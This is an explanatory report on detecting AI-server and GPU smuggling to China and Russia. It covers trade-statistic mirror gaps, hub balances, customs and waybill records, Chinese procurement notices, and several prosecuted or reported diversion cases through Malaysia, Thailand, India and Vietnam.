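Lawful demand is the difference that causes the most difficulty for anyone using trade statistics. Kyrgyzstan imported few of the goods before the war and had little use for them, so even modest imports looked suspicious. Hong Kong, the Emirates and Türkiye import so much for other purposes that Risinger and Hilgenstock consider it unfeasible to attribute increased shipments there to evasion. The same problem applies to AI servers in Malaysia and Singapore, whose data-centre industries are growing quickly. There is also no proper baseline from before the controls, because deliveries of the H100 began at about the time the US first imposed them. If a hub imports 50,000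 servers and 2,000 go on to China, the diverted share is 4%, which is probably smaller than the error in any outside estimate of what the hub's data centres need.

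## Comparing national trade statistics to find missing servers

Most trading countries publish monthly import and export figures by product and partner country. An analyst with no other data can use these figures for two calculations. The first is the mirror comparison that economists used for trade with Russia's neighbours. The second, a hub balance, starts with the number of servers that entered a hub and subtracts those that left and those that local data centres could plausibly be using. Neither calculation requires help from a company or a customs service, so they are an easy way to decide which routes to investigate further.

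### Choosing the codes

Countries share HS codes down to six digits, and AI hardware can travel under several of them.

| HS code | Scope, in brief | AI hardware it may include |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.41 and 8471.49 | Complete computers and computer systems | Some servers and racks |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Nvidia's DGX and HGX servers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some servers and accelerator boards |
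| 8473.30 | Computer parts | Accelerator boards |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare chips |

Nvidia uses code 8471.50 for its servers and 8473.30 for its accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Other companies and analysts use different codes. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data website OEC, uses 8471.80 for servers and 8542.31 as a stand-in for AI chips. World imports in 2023 were $35 billion under 8471.80 and $304 billion under 8542.31, which also covers the processors in phones, cars and washing machines. If a hub imported an extra $1 billion of accelerators, the world total for 8542.31 would change by only a third of one percent.

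The safest choice is to add up all of heading 8471 and code 8473.30, and to look at 8542.31 separately. The wider total includes more laptops, but it still captures a server that the exporter declares as a processing unit and the importer declares as a part. It also captures some servers that are falsely described. In June 2026, Malaysian customs found 72 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The shipper had declared them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). A search limited to server codes would probably have missed them.

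Value per kilogram helps distinguish AI servers from laptops and office servers. An eight-chip H100 server is worth about $2,300 a kilogram, while laptops and office servers are worth very roughly $400. If a hub imports 200 tonnes of goods under heading 8471 in a month, worth $230 million, the average is $1,150 a kilogram. That would fit a mixture with about 40% AI servers by weight and almost 80% by value, or some 600 AI servers. This is only a rough guide, since memory and bare processors are also expensive for their weight.

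### Calculating the gap and the balance

With the codes settled, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Download the factory country's monthly exports to the hub, with values, weights and quantities, going back at least two years before the period of interest.
2. Download the hub's imports from that country and from everywhere else.
3. Download the hub's exports by destination, with re-exports separate if the hub publishes them, and the imports that each destination reports from the hub. Mainland China and Hong Kong publish separate figures, so both are needed.
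4. Convert everything to one currency and add up at least three months at a time.
5. Calculate the mirror gap for each leg and the balance for the hub.

The mirror gap is:

mirror gap = imports reported by the buyer's country − exports reported by the seller's country

A negative gap in trade into the hub means that goods left the factory country but never entered the hub's figures, as happened with European goods bound for Kyrgyzstan. A positive gap in trade out of the hub means that the destination received goods that the hub did not record sending there, which would happen if smugglers lied to customs in the hub and told the truth on arrival.

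The hub balance is:

hub balance = imports − re-exports − plausible domestic installation

If the hub has server factories, the analyst must add their output and subtract the imported parts used to make it. Trade figures don't show how many servers are installed domestically, so the analyst has to infer this from estimates of data-centre space or electricity use.

Analysts can also measure re-exports by using either the hub's own figure or the imports its partners report from it. Suppose a hub imports $1,000 million of servers, reports $200 million of re-exports, and has data centres that could have taken $600 million, leaving a balance of $200 million. If its partners report importing $350 million from the hub, using their figure reduces the balance to $50 million. This doesn't make the other $150 million of trade lawful, but the analyst now knows which country received it.

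### Why honest figures disagree

Freight and insurance can add several percent to the import value of coal or furniture, but they add very little to that of AI servers. Air freight at $10 a kilogram would cost $1,300 for a $300,000 machine, less than half of one percent of its value. Timing is also a small problem for goods that travel by air. A server that leaves Taipei on 31 March may enter Malaysia's figures in April, but a three-month total will include most air shipments in both countries' figures.

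A much bigger problem is that exporters and importers can name different partner countries for the same goods. Exporters report the last destination they know of, while many importing countries list goods by origin. If a Taiwanese manufacturer sells a server to a Singapore distributor who later sells it to a Malaysian customer, Taiwan may record an export to Singapore, while Malaysia records an import from Taiwan. Singapore will then appear to be missing a server, and Malaysia will appear to have an extra one.

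Such gaps can be large and last for years. From 2010 to 2019, the United States recorded about 14% more imports from China than China reported as exports to it, according to an analysis by CFR, an American foreign-policy institute. Trade through Hong Kong traditionally pushed the American figure up, because China might record Hong Kong as the destination while American customs recorded China as the origin. The gap reversed from 2020, so it came to only 1.3% over 2018 to 2024 as a whole, and neither the earlier gap nor its reversal is visible in that total.

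The way a country records goods in free trade zones can leave them out of its trade figures entirely. According to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*, the 72 servers had landed in the airport's free trade zone with paperwork that listed Malaysia as a transit stop. If they had flown on unnoticed, they might never have appeared in Malaysia's import or export figures.

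Statistical offices also withhold figures that would expose a single company's business, for example by moving them to a broader code or an unspecified partner. This is likely in a hub with only one or two large server importers. The exporter and importer may also classify the same servers differently. If the exporter reports $50 million under 8471.50 and the importer reports it under 8471.80, the import data will show a shortfall in the first code and an equal surplus in the second. Adding the two codes together removes both discrepancies.

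Most of these distortions change slowly, so it is useful to compare a gap with past gaps on the same route and with gaps for similar products. A gap that has been 15% for ten years is probably due to differences in how the countries record trade. If it jumps to 80% within a few months, and only for expensive computers, the analyst has reason to investigate.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Taiwan assembles a large share of the world's AI servers, and its exports to Malaysia are the best-known example of suspicious trade figures. The figures below are from Taiwan's International Trade Administration, as reported in the press. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) provides those for the later months.

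| Month | Exports to Malaysia |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | $3.4 million |
| March 2024 | $402 million |
| January 2025 | $1.12 billion |
| February 2025 | About $0.6 billion |
| March 2025 | $1.87 billion |
| April 2025 | $2.74 billion |

Beven's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* gives a first-quarter total of $3.6 billion, and the February figure is that total minus the other two months. The March 2025 figure was 366% higher than a year earlier.

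The sources are less clear about what the money bought. Tom's Hardware first described the March figure as all computer systems under heading 8471, including laptops, but the post it quoted, by the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim, named a narrower group, 8471.8. In later reports, both Tom's Hardware and Beven called the goods GPUs, which are processors used as AI accelerators. Customs has no code for GPUs, so that label is an interpretation.

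The size is also uncertain. The market-research firm TrendForce (2025) put March at $2.40 billion, the first four months at $6.45 billion and the whole of 2024 at $4.88 billion. A broader product code could explain the higher figure for March, but the four-month total should then be higher too, at almost $6.9 billion if the other months are taken from the table. All the versions show a steep increase, but they differ by roughly $500 million for March, which is a fair estimate of the uncertainty in outsiders' monthly figures.

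Malaysia's official statistics broadly support the increase. In May 2025 its imports of capital goods, which include servers and many other machines, were 22.7 billion ringgit, according to Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* (2025). That was 63.7%, or about $2 billion, more than a year earlier. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia had grown by a similar amount. This is weaker evidence than a true mirror comparison, which would need Malaysia's imports from Taiwan under the same product codes.

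The surge does not seem to have continued at that pace. In December 2025, Malaysia's imports of all goods from Taiwan were 1.1 billion ringgit (about $270 million) higher than a year earlier (Department of Statistics Malaysia, 2026). The department's figures also show that capital-goods imports were 18.5 billion ringgit in May 2026, down 18.3% from a year earlier but still a third higher than in May 2024.

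Meanwhile, Taiwan's worldwide exports of computing products, including servers, almost doubled in January and February 2026 to $18.21 billion, according to Taipei Times (2026). BusinessToday's *Taiwan's Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia's E&E Sector* (2026) reports that Taiwan's total exports rose 44.2% to $574.3 billion in the first eight months of 2026. These totals cover every destination, so they can't extend the Malaysian series, but they provide a benchmark, since a hub whose server imports doubled in early 2026 was only keeping up with the market.

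The December 2026 figures are the next ones to watch. If Nvidia has halted server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under heading 8471 should drop sharply. A simultaneous jump in exports to a hub the new US licensing rule doesn't cover could be an early sign of a new route.

### Why the surge is weak evidence

The timing of the increase could reflect illegal re-export, but lawful buyers also had reasons to act at those times. Exports from Taiwan first rose sharply in December 2023, just after the United States tightened its chip controls, and peaked again shortly before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May 2025. Chinese companies that could no longer import accelerators could rent them in Malaysia, which was generally legal, and Malaysian cloud companies had good reason to stock up before a new licensing rule. Heim suggested two possible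 explanations, a rush before the deadline and processing in Malaysia before shipment elsewhere.

Malaysia was also building data centres on a large scale. Johor, the state across the border from Singapore, had 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in early 2021 and more than 1,500 by 2024, including sites under construction and planned sites, according to property-market figures that Beven cites. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

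Factories in Malaysia also make the trade data harder to interpret. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese company, has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and Supermicro's new plant there began shipping at the end of 2024. In July 2025, TrendForce (2025) cited a figure of up to 5,000 racks a month for the Supermicro plant. Some of what Taiwan sent in early 2025 may have been boards for these assembly lines. If so, the finished machines would leave Malaysia under a different code and with a higher value, and an analyst could mistake ordinary manufacturing for re-export.

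### Servers that China recorded and Malaysia didn't

The leg from Malaysia to China provides stronger evidence. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the two countries' records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The gap is $3.2 billion, or about 10,700 eight-chip servers at $300,000 each.

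Smuggling would explain why China recorded servers arriving from Malaysia that Malaysia didn't record leaving. Data-centre construction in Malaysia can't explain this, because the servers arrived in China. A shipper has to hide the goods from Malaysian customs, especially since Malaysia introduced its permit requirement in 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling chips under US export control isn't illegal in China, so the Chinese importer has less to fear from declaring the servers accurately.

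Juniewicz's title calls the data "consistent with" smuggling, which is about the strongest conclusion a mirror gap can support. China normally lists imports by country of origin, so a server built in Taiwan should be listed under Taiwan even if someone smuggled it through Malaysia. Imports listed under Malaysia should be machines assembled there, unless importers declared the wrong origin. If a Johor factory sells ordinary office servers to a Hong Kong wholesaler, who resells them in Shenzhen, Malaysia will record exports to Hong Kong and China will record imports from Malaysia. This creates a mirror gap without any false statement or controlled chip.

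An analyst can test this explanation by checking whether Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore rose by about $3 billion over the same two years. If they did, indirect trade could account for the gap, but it could not if those exports barely changed. The value per kilogram of China's imports would also help, because goods worth $400 per kilogram would probably be ordinary computers, while goods worth $2,000 per kilogram probably would not.

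A shift in trade that resembles rerouting can have another explanation. In 2025, China's imports of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion and those from Singapore rose over 17% to $5.7 billion, while direct imports from the United States fell more than 34%, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis of Chinese customs data reported by KrASIA. American toolmakers have factories in both Malaysia and Singapore and may have supplied China from there.

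### An invented hub with 4,000 unexplained servers

The following numbers are invented. A hub imports 10,000 eight-chip AI servers in a year and reports no re-exports. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts, so running them all takes 100 megawatts. The analyst finds from planning documents and operators' announcements that data centres with suitable power and cooling can supply 60 megawatts to new servers. That is enough for 6,000, so the hub balance is the remaining 4,000 servers, worth about $1.2 billion.

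None of the 4,000 need have gone to a restricted destination. The analyst makes further inquiries and finds three partial explanations:

| Explanation | Servers | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company bought early and put the machines in storage | 1,500 | Warehouse and insurance records, or a count |
| A 15-megawatt hall will open four months late | 1,500 | The grid-connection date and the customer's contract |
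| A distributor lawfully sold servers to Japan but declared them as parts | 700 | Japanese import figures and the distributor's invoices |

That leaves 300 servers, fewer than the likely error in the estimate. If the average server draws 8 kilowatts, 60 megawatts can run 7,500 of them and the original balance falls to 2,500. If it draws 12 kilowatts, the balance rises to 5,000. If the available power could also be anywhere from 50 to 70 megawatts, the balance ranges from 1,250 to about 5,800, before accounting for storage or delays.

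A balance of zero wouldn't rule out re-export either. If the data centres could supply 100 megawatts but 40 of those were idle, the same 4,000 servers could have left the hub without causing an apparent shortage of space. Electricity consumption is therefore a better measure than capacity, though utilities seldom publish it for individual sites.

Stored chips have complicated at least one inquiry. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents Nvidia hardware to Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. An Nvidia audit found about 86,000 of them, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for, the equivalent of 6,250 eight-chip servers. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how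 many each site held. Megaspeed denies smuggling. An analyst counting only operating data centres would have treated the chips in those warehouses as missing.

Construction delays may become more common. Bankers said in November 2026 that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Servers already ordered for those sites could remain in storage for months.

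### The power test in Malaysia and Thailand

TrendForce's totals for Malaysia for 2024 and the first four months of 2025 add up to about $11.3 billion. If all of that had been spent on eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, it would have paid for about 38,000 of them, which would draw about 380 megawatts. This is a high estimate because some of the money was spent on other equipment and some of the machines may have been for export.

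Johor's 1,500 megawatts could hold that many servers if developers finished everything they had planned, but not if less than a quarter was running by April 2025. A fair share of any working capacity would also have belonged to tenants with no AI servers. The published total doesn't show how much capacity was in use, so it can't establish whether the servers would fit. The 10,700 servers in the Chinese mirror gap would need only about 107 megawatts, too little for their absence to be detectable given this uncertainty. For Malaysia, the mirror comparison is much more informative than the hub balance.

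Thailand is a clearer case because a single buyer stood out. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China. In that case, a Bangkok company, OBON, reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the shipments contained around 80,000 chips, or 10,000 eight-chip servers.

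Even here, the national total doesn't rule out an innocent explanation, since a few hundred megawatts is more than 100. The stronger evidence concerns the buyer, which, according to the indictment, "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was purchasing. That allegation is unproven, but an investigator can check it by visiting the company's sites.

Singapore shows why the calculation should start from shipments rather than billing. Customers who gave Singapore as their billing location generated about 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but shipments to the country accounted for 1–2%, according to statements by Nvidia and the Singaporean government reported in Fortune (2025). A hub balance based on billing would start with nine to eighteen times as many servers as were shipped there, and nearly all of them would appear to be missing.

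### From a gap to a case

Trade totals are most useful for choosing where to look. The $3.2 billion gap between Malaysia's and China's figures is a good reason to examine server shipments on that route in 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't identify a seller or chip model, or show that any particular shipment needed a licence.

Investigators who do have such details have so far documented much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the mirror gap. Either most diverted servers are missing from the records that C4ADS used, or much of the gap has another cause, and the national totals don't show which is true.

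In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace servers that had reportedly turned up in Shanghai, and said it had shipped them to a company in Malaysia in late 2025, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Those shipments would appear in Taiwan's trade figures as ordinary exports to Malaysia.

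Malaysia's government can investigate in more detail than an outside analyst because its customs service holds the individual declarations behind the published totals. In November 2026, a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

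## Tracing single shipments in customs and carrier records

The customs declarations behind national trade totals can identify a seller, which the totals can't. Companies such as ImportGenius, Panjiva and NBD collect declarations and shipping manifests from dozens of countries and sell access to them. A typical entry gives the date, the importer and exporter, the HS code, the quantity, the value and a description that the shipper or a customs broker typed in. The description is the most useful part for AI servers because it may include a model name.

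### Which records are for sale

Coverage of the countries that matter for AI chips is uneven.

| Place | What a paying outsider can usually get |
|---|---|
| India and Vietnam | Import and export declarations for air and sea cargo, with company names, descriptions, quantities and values |
| Malaysia | Records of some shipments, with gaps |
| Singapore, Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates | Little or nothing from their own customs services |
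| United States | Manifests for sea cargo, but not for air cargo, and no export declarations |
| Mainland China | Few customs records that name companies, but many public procurement notices |

When a hub keeps its customs records private, some of its trade still appears in the records of its trading partners. If a Singapore company sells servers to a buyer in Mumbai, for example, the Indian import declaration names the Singapore seller. Neither Singapore nor Hong Kong publishes declarations, so outsiders can't see a sale from the same company to a Hong Kong buyer. Trade with the countries that publish the most records is therefore the best documented, whether or not most diversion happens there.

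Records can also become unavailable. In 2022 India made it an offence to publish traders' declarations without authorisation, punishable by up to six months in prison, although vendors were still selling Indian records from 2024. Vendors don't always explain how they obtained their data. To use an entry in court, a prosecutor would normally have to get the original from the customs service.

### Air waybills and US export filings

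AI servers usually travel by air, which leaves fewer public records than sea freight. A shipping line issues a bill of lading for each consignment and lists it on the ship's manifest. US law makes sea manifests public, though a company can ask customs to withhold its name for two years at a time. Panjiva sued to get aircraft manifests as well, but in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the disclosure law covers only ships.

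Goods sent by air often have two air waybills. A freight forwarder that combines several customers' cargo gets one master waybill from the airline, which lists the forwarder as shipper and the forwarder's agent at the destination airport as consignee. The forwarder then issues a house waybill to each customer. Only the house waybill names the real seller and buyer, so even an investigator with the airline's records might find just two logistics firms. An investigator who has a waybill number can often enter it on the airline's website and see the airports, dates, weight and number of pieces.

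For goods leaving the United States, the most informative record is the Electronic Export Information. Exporters generally have to file it if the goods under one customs code are worth more than $2,500 or need a licence. It includes the exporter, the forwarder, the final consignee and its type (such as a reseller or a direct user), the country of ultimate destination, the value and the ECCN.

These filings are confidential by law. Customs officers and BIS agents can search them, but journalists, researchers and most companies cannot. American officials have no such advantage for servers shipped from Taiwan.

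### Matching one shipment to the next

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Search the descriptions for model names and part numbers. "H100" finds accelerators sold under that name, "XE9680" finds a Dell server that can hold eight of them, and "900-21010-0000-000" is Nvidia's part number for an H100 card.
2. Remove false hits with the HS code and the value per unit. An "A100" that costs $40 isn't the Nvidia accelerator of that name, the H100's predecessor.
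3. Download all the imports and exports of each company found, and pair them by product, quantity, value and date.
4. Work out who the companies are, using company registers, addresses, websites and stock-exchange filings. One firm may appear under several spellings.
5. Look for the same models in procurement notices and contracts in the restricted destination.

The third step takes the most judgment. Suppose a trading company in Hanoi has these records, which are invented:

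| Date | Direction | Partner | Description | Servers | Value per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Import | Supplier in Taipei | GPU server, 8 × H100 | 12 | $270,000 |
| 15 March | Export | Trader A in Hong Kong | AI server, H100 80GB | 7 | $310,000 |
| 22 March | Export | Trader B in Hong Kong | Server system with GPU | 5 | $312,000 |

The two exports add up to the 12 servers imported, both left within 18 days, and the price rose by about 15%, a plausible markup. If the company handled no other servers that spring, the exported servers are almost certainly the ones it imported. If it imported a dozen every week and also sold to Vietnamese data centres, the match would be much weaker, because the 12 exported servers could have come from several deliveries.

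The export on 15 March is suspicious even without a match, because sending an H100 to Hong Kong requires a US licence wherever the seller bought it. A match helps identify the Taipei supplier, which may have the serial numbers and the buyer's promises about where the servers would go. An outside investigator still can't check whether the exporter had a licence, because BIS keeps applications confidential. Until 2026, BIS refused most applications for chips like these, so earlier shipments were probably unlicensed.

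### Dell servers from Malaysia to Russia through India

The largest shipment trail that journalists have published leads to Russia. In October 2024, Bloomberg used data from ImportGenius and NBD to examine exports by Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai. According to the report, which The Edge Malaysia republished, Shreya sent 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August that year, at an average price of $260,000 and a total of about $300 million.

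Bloomberg found specifications for 998 of the servers, and all of those had H100s. With eight to a machine, that is nearly 8,000 accelerators.

Bloomberg compared two sets of records to find where the servers came from. Shipping documents for at least 834 of the servers listed Malaysia as the country of origin. Indian import data showed 1,407 units of the same model arriving from Malaysia between March and August. India had imported enough, at about the right time, to supply all of Shreya's exports with nearly 300 left over.

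The records match well for India as a whole but only partly for Shreya. Dell's Indian subsidiary ordered the servers from Malaysia, and the documents list the Singapore branch of another Dell company as the supplier. The machines later changed hands inside India, perhaps more than once, and domestic sales have no customs declarations. Dell could fill this gap by using the serial numbers to check which customers bought the servers. Dell told Bloomberg that it had stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and acts against partners that break its rules.

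According to company records, Shreya's founder set it up in Moscow in 1995 to distribute medicines. Its first recorded non-medical export in the period Bloomberg studied was $755,333 of computer hardware in September 2022, to a Russian trading company called Lanprint. The United States imposed sanctions on Lanprint a year later, but Shreya had stopped dealing with it two months earlier and had begun selling to Main Chain, a company registered in January 2023. Main Chain's director had previously run two tourism businesses. A second exporter to Main Chain, Hayers Infotech, shared Shreya's address in Mumbai, and the two companies had sent $434 million of technology to Russia since February 2022.

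These are press findings rather than charges, and Shreya did not answer Bloomberg's questions. India has not joined the sanctions, so the exports were legal under Indian law. The EAR still applied to the accelerators, and sending them to Russia required a US licence.

The trail may have been so clear because the trade was legal in India. An exporter who breaks no local law can give customs the correct model, price and destination. A Malaysian exporter who needs a permit to send the same server to Hong Kong has a reason to leave out at least one of those details.

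### Shipments to China through Vietnam and Malaysia

The shipments to China traced in published work are much smaller. In May 2025 All Eyes on Wagner, a group of open-source investigators, reported six shipments of A100 and H100 accelerators, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. The group searched export data for the product names and then tried to identify the firms that sent and received the chips.

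Tracing single shipments worked well for the Vietnamese route. In July and October 2024, Etron Vietnam Technologies sent consignments of 8 and 16 A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong. An electronics trade association linked Etron Vietnam to the website of a Chinese company, and a press article identified Elb as a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, an electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai. The exporter and the buyer seem to have belonged to the same group. A100s bound for Hong Kong would generally have needed a licence even if the manufacturer was moving them between its own sites for testing or repair.

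In Malaysia, the freight forwarder United Despatch Agent was the exporter on two consignments that flew to China with Malaysia Airlines in February and March 2025. The consignments were described as "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". The forwarder's customer was not listed in the data. For the Chinese buyer, Chengdu Huo Feng Technology, All Eyes on Wagner found only an address in a high-tech zone in Chengdu.

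GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards, and no GeForce H100 exists. The investigators suspected that somebody had chosen the label to disguise a restricted product. That is possible, but the label would be a better disguise without "H100", and a clerk who knew little about Nvidia's products could easily have written it by mistake.

It is also unclear how many accelerators the "baseboard" carried. All Eyes on Wagner took it to be a single A100 card, but Nvidia's A100 baseboards normally carry four or eight accelerators. The declared value would help determine the number.

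C4ADS ran a larger search for its September 2026 report, combining South-East Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company data. The 50 shipments it found going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia averaged $268,000, a little less than the price of one eight-chip H100 server. C4ADS counted only accelerators explicitly mentioned in the records, and thinks its total is almost certainly too low.

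Such small consignments could mean that smugglers prefer to ship a few machines at a time, or that small shipments are the easiest to find. A small dealer reselling eight A100s may copy the product name from the supplier's invoice, while an organised network moving hundreds of servers has more reason to control its paperwork. The database isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because it contains only the consignments that somebody described accurately.

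### Procurement notices in China

Investigators can also start with the chips' users. Chinese public universities, ministries and military units publish tenders and contract awards, which often specify the hardware and name the supplier. Buying a restricted Nvidia accelerator isn't illegal in China, so a university has little reason to hide the purchase.

In 2024 C4ADS and the New York Times reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Some were on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. C4ADS also found a Vietnamese company that seemed to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips. Trade records linked the company to a shipment of similar hardware to a consignee in Beijing. Similar hardware is weaker evidence of re-export than an exact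 match of model and quantity, but it gives investigators a company to examine.

Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies, including shell companies and commercial intermediaries. Many of the records named Nvidia products and appeared on official military procurement channels.

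The 2026 C4ADS investigation covered contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found at least 56 restricted accelerators worth about $1.7 million, or some $30,000 each. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives several examples from the documents:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, awarded a contract that included four A100s. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.
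- Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards for remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded the contract.
- A health-science centre at Peking University bought Nvidia network equipment in one lot with a Dell storage unit and a Huawei server.

The accelerators were often a small part of a large order with many products and vendors. A search of tender titles would miss most of them, so an investigator has to read the equipment lists.

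A procurement notice is limited evidence of smuggling. It shows that a buyer wants the equipment, which may never arrive. Even a completed purchase could involve old stock that a reseller might have kept from when sales were lawful. Nvidia lawfully sold A100s in China until the 2022 controls, then designed the slower A800, which it could sell there until October 2023. A notice for H100s is stronger evidence, because very few could have entered China lawfully.

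Connecting a purchase to a shipment is also hard. The supplier in a Chinese contract is often a local reseller, and the accelerators may have changed hands several times since crossing the border. C4ADS presents the university purchases and the South-East Asian shipments as separate pathways. Linking them would require serial numbers or a company named in both sets of documents.

### Two Los Angeles cases

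Prosecutors can compare shipment records with invoices, bank transfers and private messages. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who worked for ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles, with exporting AI accelerators to China without a licence. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the company opened shortly after the licence requirement began in October 2022.

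The affidavit describes a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones, all to freight and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. A freight forwarder can be a legitimate consignee, so the shipments alone might have passed as ordinary trade. But ALX received no payments from the companies to which it had supposedly exported the goods. It received numerous payments from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

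In 2023 ALX allegedly told Supermicro that an order invoiced at more than $28.4 million was for a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not confirm that the accelerators had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the address given, according to court documents described in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, the order would have paid for about 95 servers.

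US customs checked the December 2024 shipment, which allegedly contained H100s and RTX 4090s under a false label. Agents later searched the ALX office and seized the defendants' phones, which prosecutors say contained messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law. The messages matter because an exporter could send an H100 to an ordinary buyer in Malaysia without a licence at the time, so the government had to show that the exporter knew the goods were going on to China.

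A Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in January 2026 to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" to China (Clough 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). The court and the alleged value match the ALX case, so the defendant was probably Geng or Yang. In June a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for what seems to be the same conspiracy (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

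The second Los Angeles case is larger and still unproven. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the computer company Earthmade, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that between 2023 and 2024 Lui and others gave US manufacturers false documents about the servers' users, sent the servers to Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, and then had them re-exported.

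IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) describes one order from the indictment. In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. They went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and the packing list correctly stated that the accelerators inside could not go to China without a licence. In March an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that the servers had been transshipped to a buyer based in China. An investigator with only the American export filing would have seen a complete and apparently lawful sale to Malaysia.

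To apply the payment test that worked against ALX, a bank would have had to check more than the payers' country. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two companies in Malaysia, which was also the declared destination, so the countries matched. Both were shipping companies, which normally charge the cargo's owner for transport and have no obvious reason to pay for hundreds of servers.

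Outsiders would have struggled to discover either scheme. Export filings are confidential, and if the goods left Los Angeles by air, their manifests were not public either. Even after the arrest, the Justice Department did not name the maker of Lui's servers (Kovar 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*), so a researcher searching Asian trade data for the same machines would not know which model to look for.

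### What a search misses

The simplest way to keep a shipment out of search results is to describe it vaguely. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that in a federal case in Houston, Alan Hao Hsu's company shipped H100s and H200s as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025. "Adapter modules" is false, but "computer servers" can accurately describe a machine with eight H100s. Many honest exporters write no more than that, so an investigator can't treat a missing model name as a warning sign.

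An investigator can search by price instead of model name. Few ordinary servers cost more than $200,000, so a query for goods under heading 8471 above that value would find many AI machines whose records don't name the model. It would also return large storage systems and whole racks declared as one unit. A shipper can avoid the filter by sending the accelerator boards separately or understating the value.

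Split consignments are hard to match. Suppose a distributor imports 40 servers and sells eight to each of five local companies, which export them through different forwarders over the next three months. The records show only imports for the distributor and only exports for the five companies. An investigator can compare the country's total imports and exports of that model, as Bloomberg did for India, but this shows only that the quantities are consistent with re-export. The comparison becomes unreliable if local data centres are also buying that model.

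Databases also contain errors. A vendor may list one declaration twice, and a quantity of eight could mean eight servers or eight accelerators in one server. Dividing the value by the quantity usually shows which, because a unit value of $37,500 is reasonable for an H100 but far too low for a complete server.

Unpublished records probably account for more missing shipments than any of these. A server that flies from Taipei to Singapore and then to Hong Kong may never appear in a database that an outsider can buy. One that changes planes in Malaysia on a through waybill may have no Malaysian import declaration, and searching more carefully doesn't help with either route.

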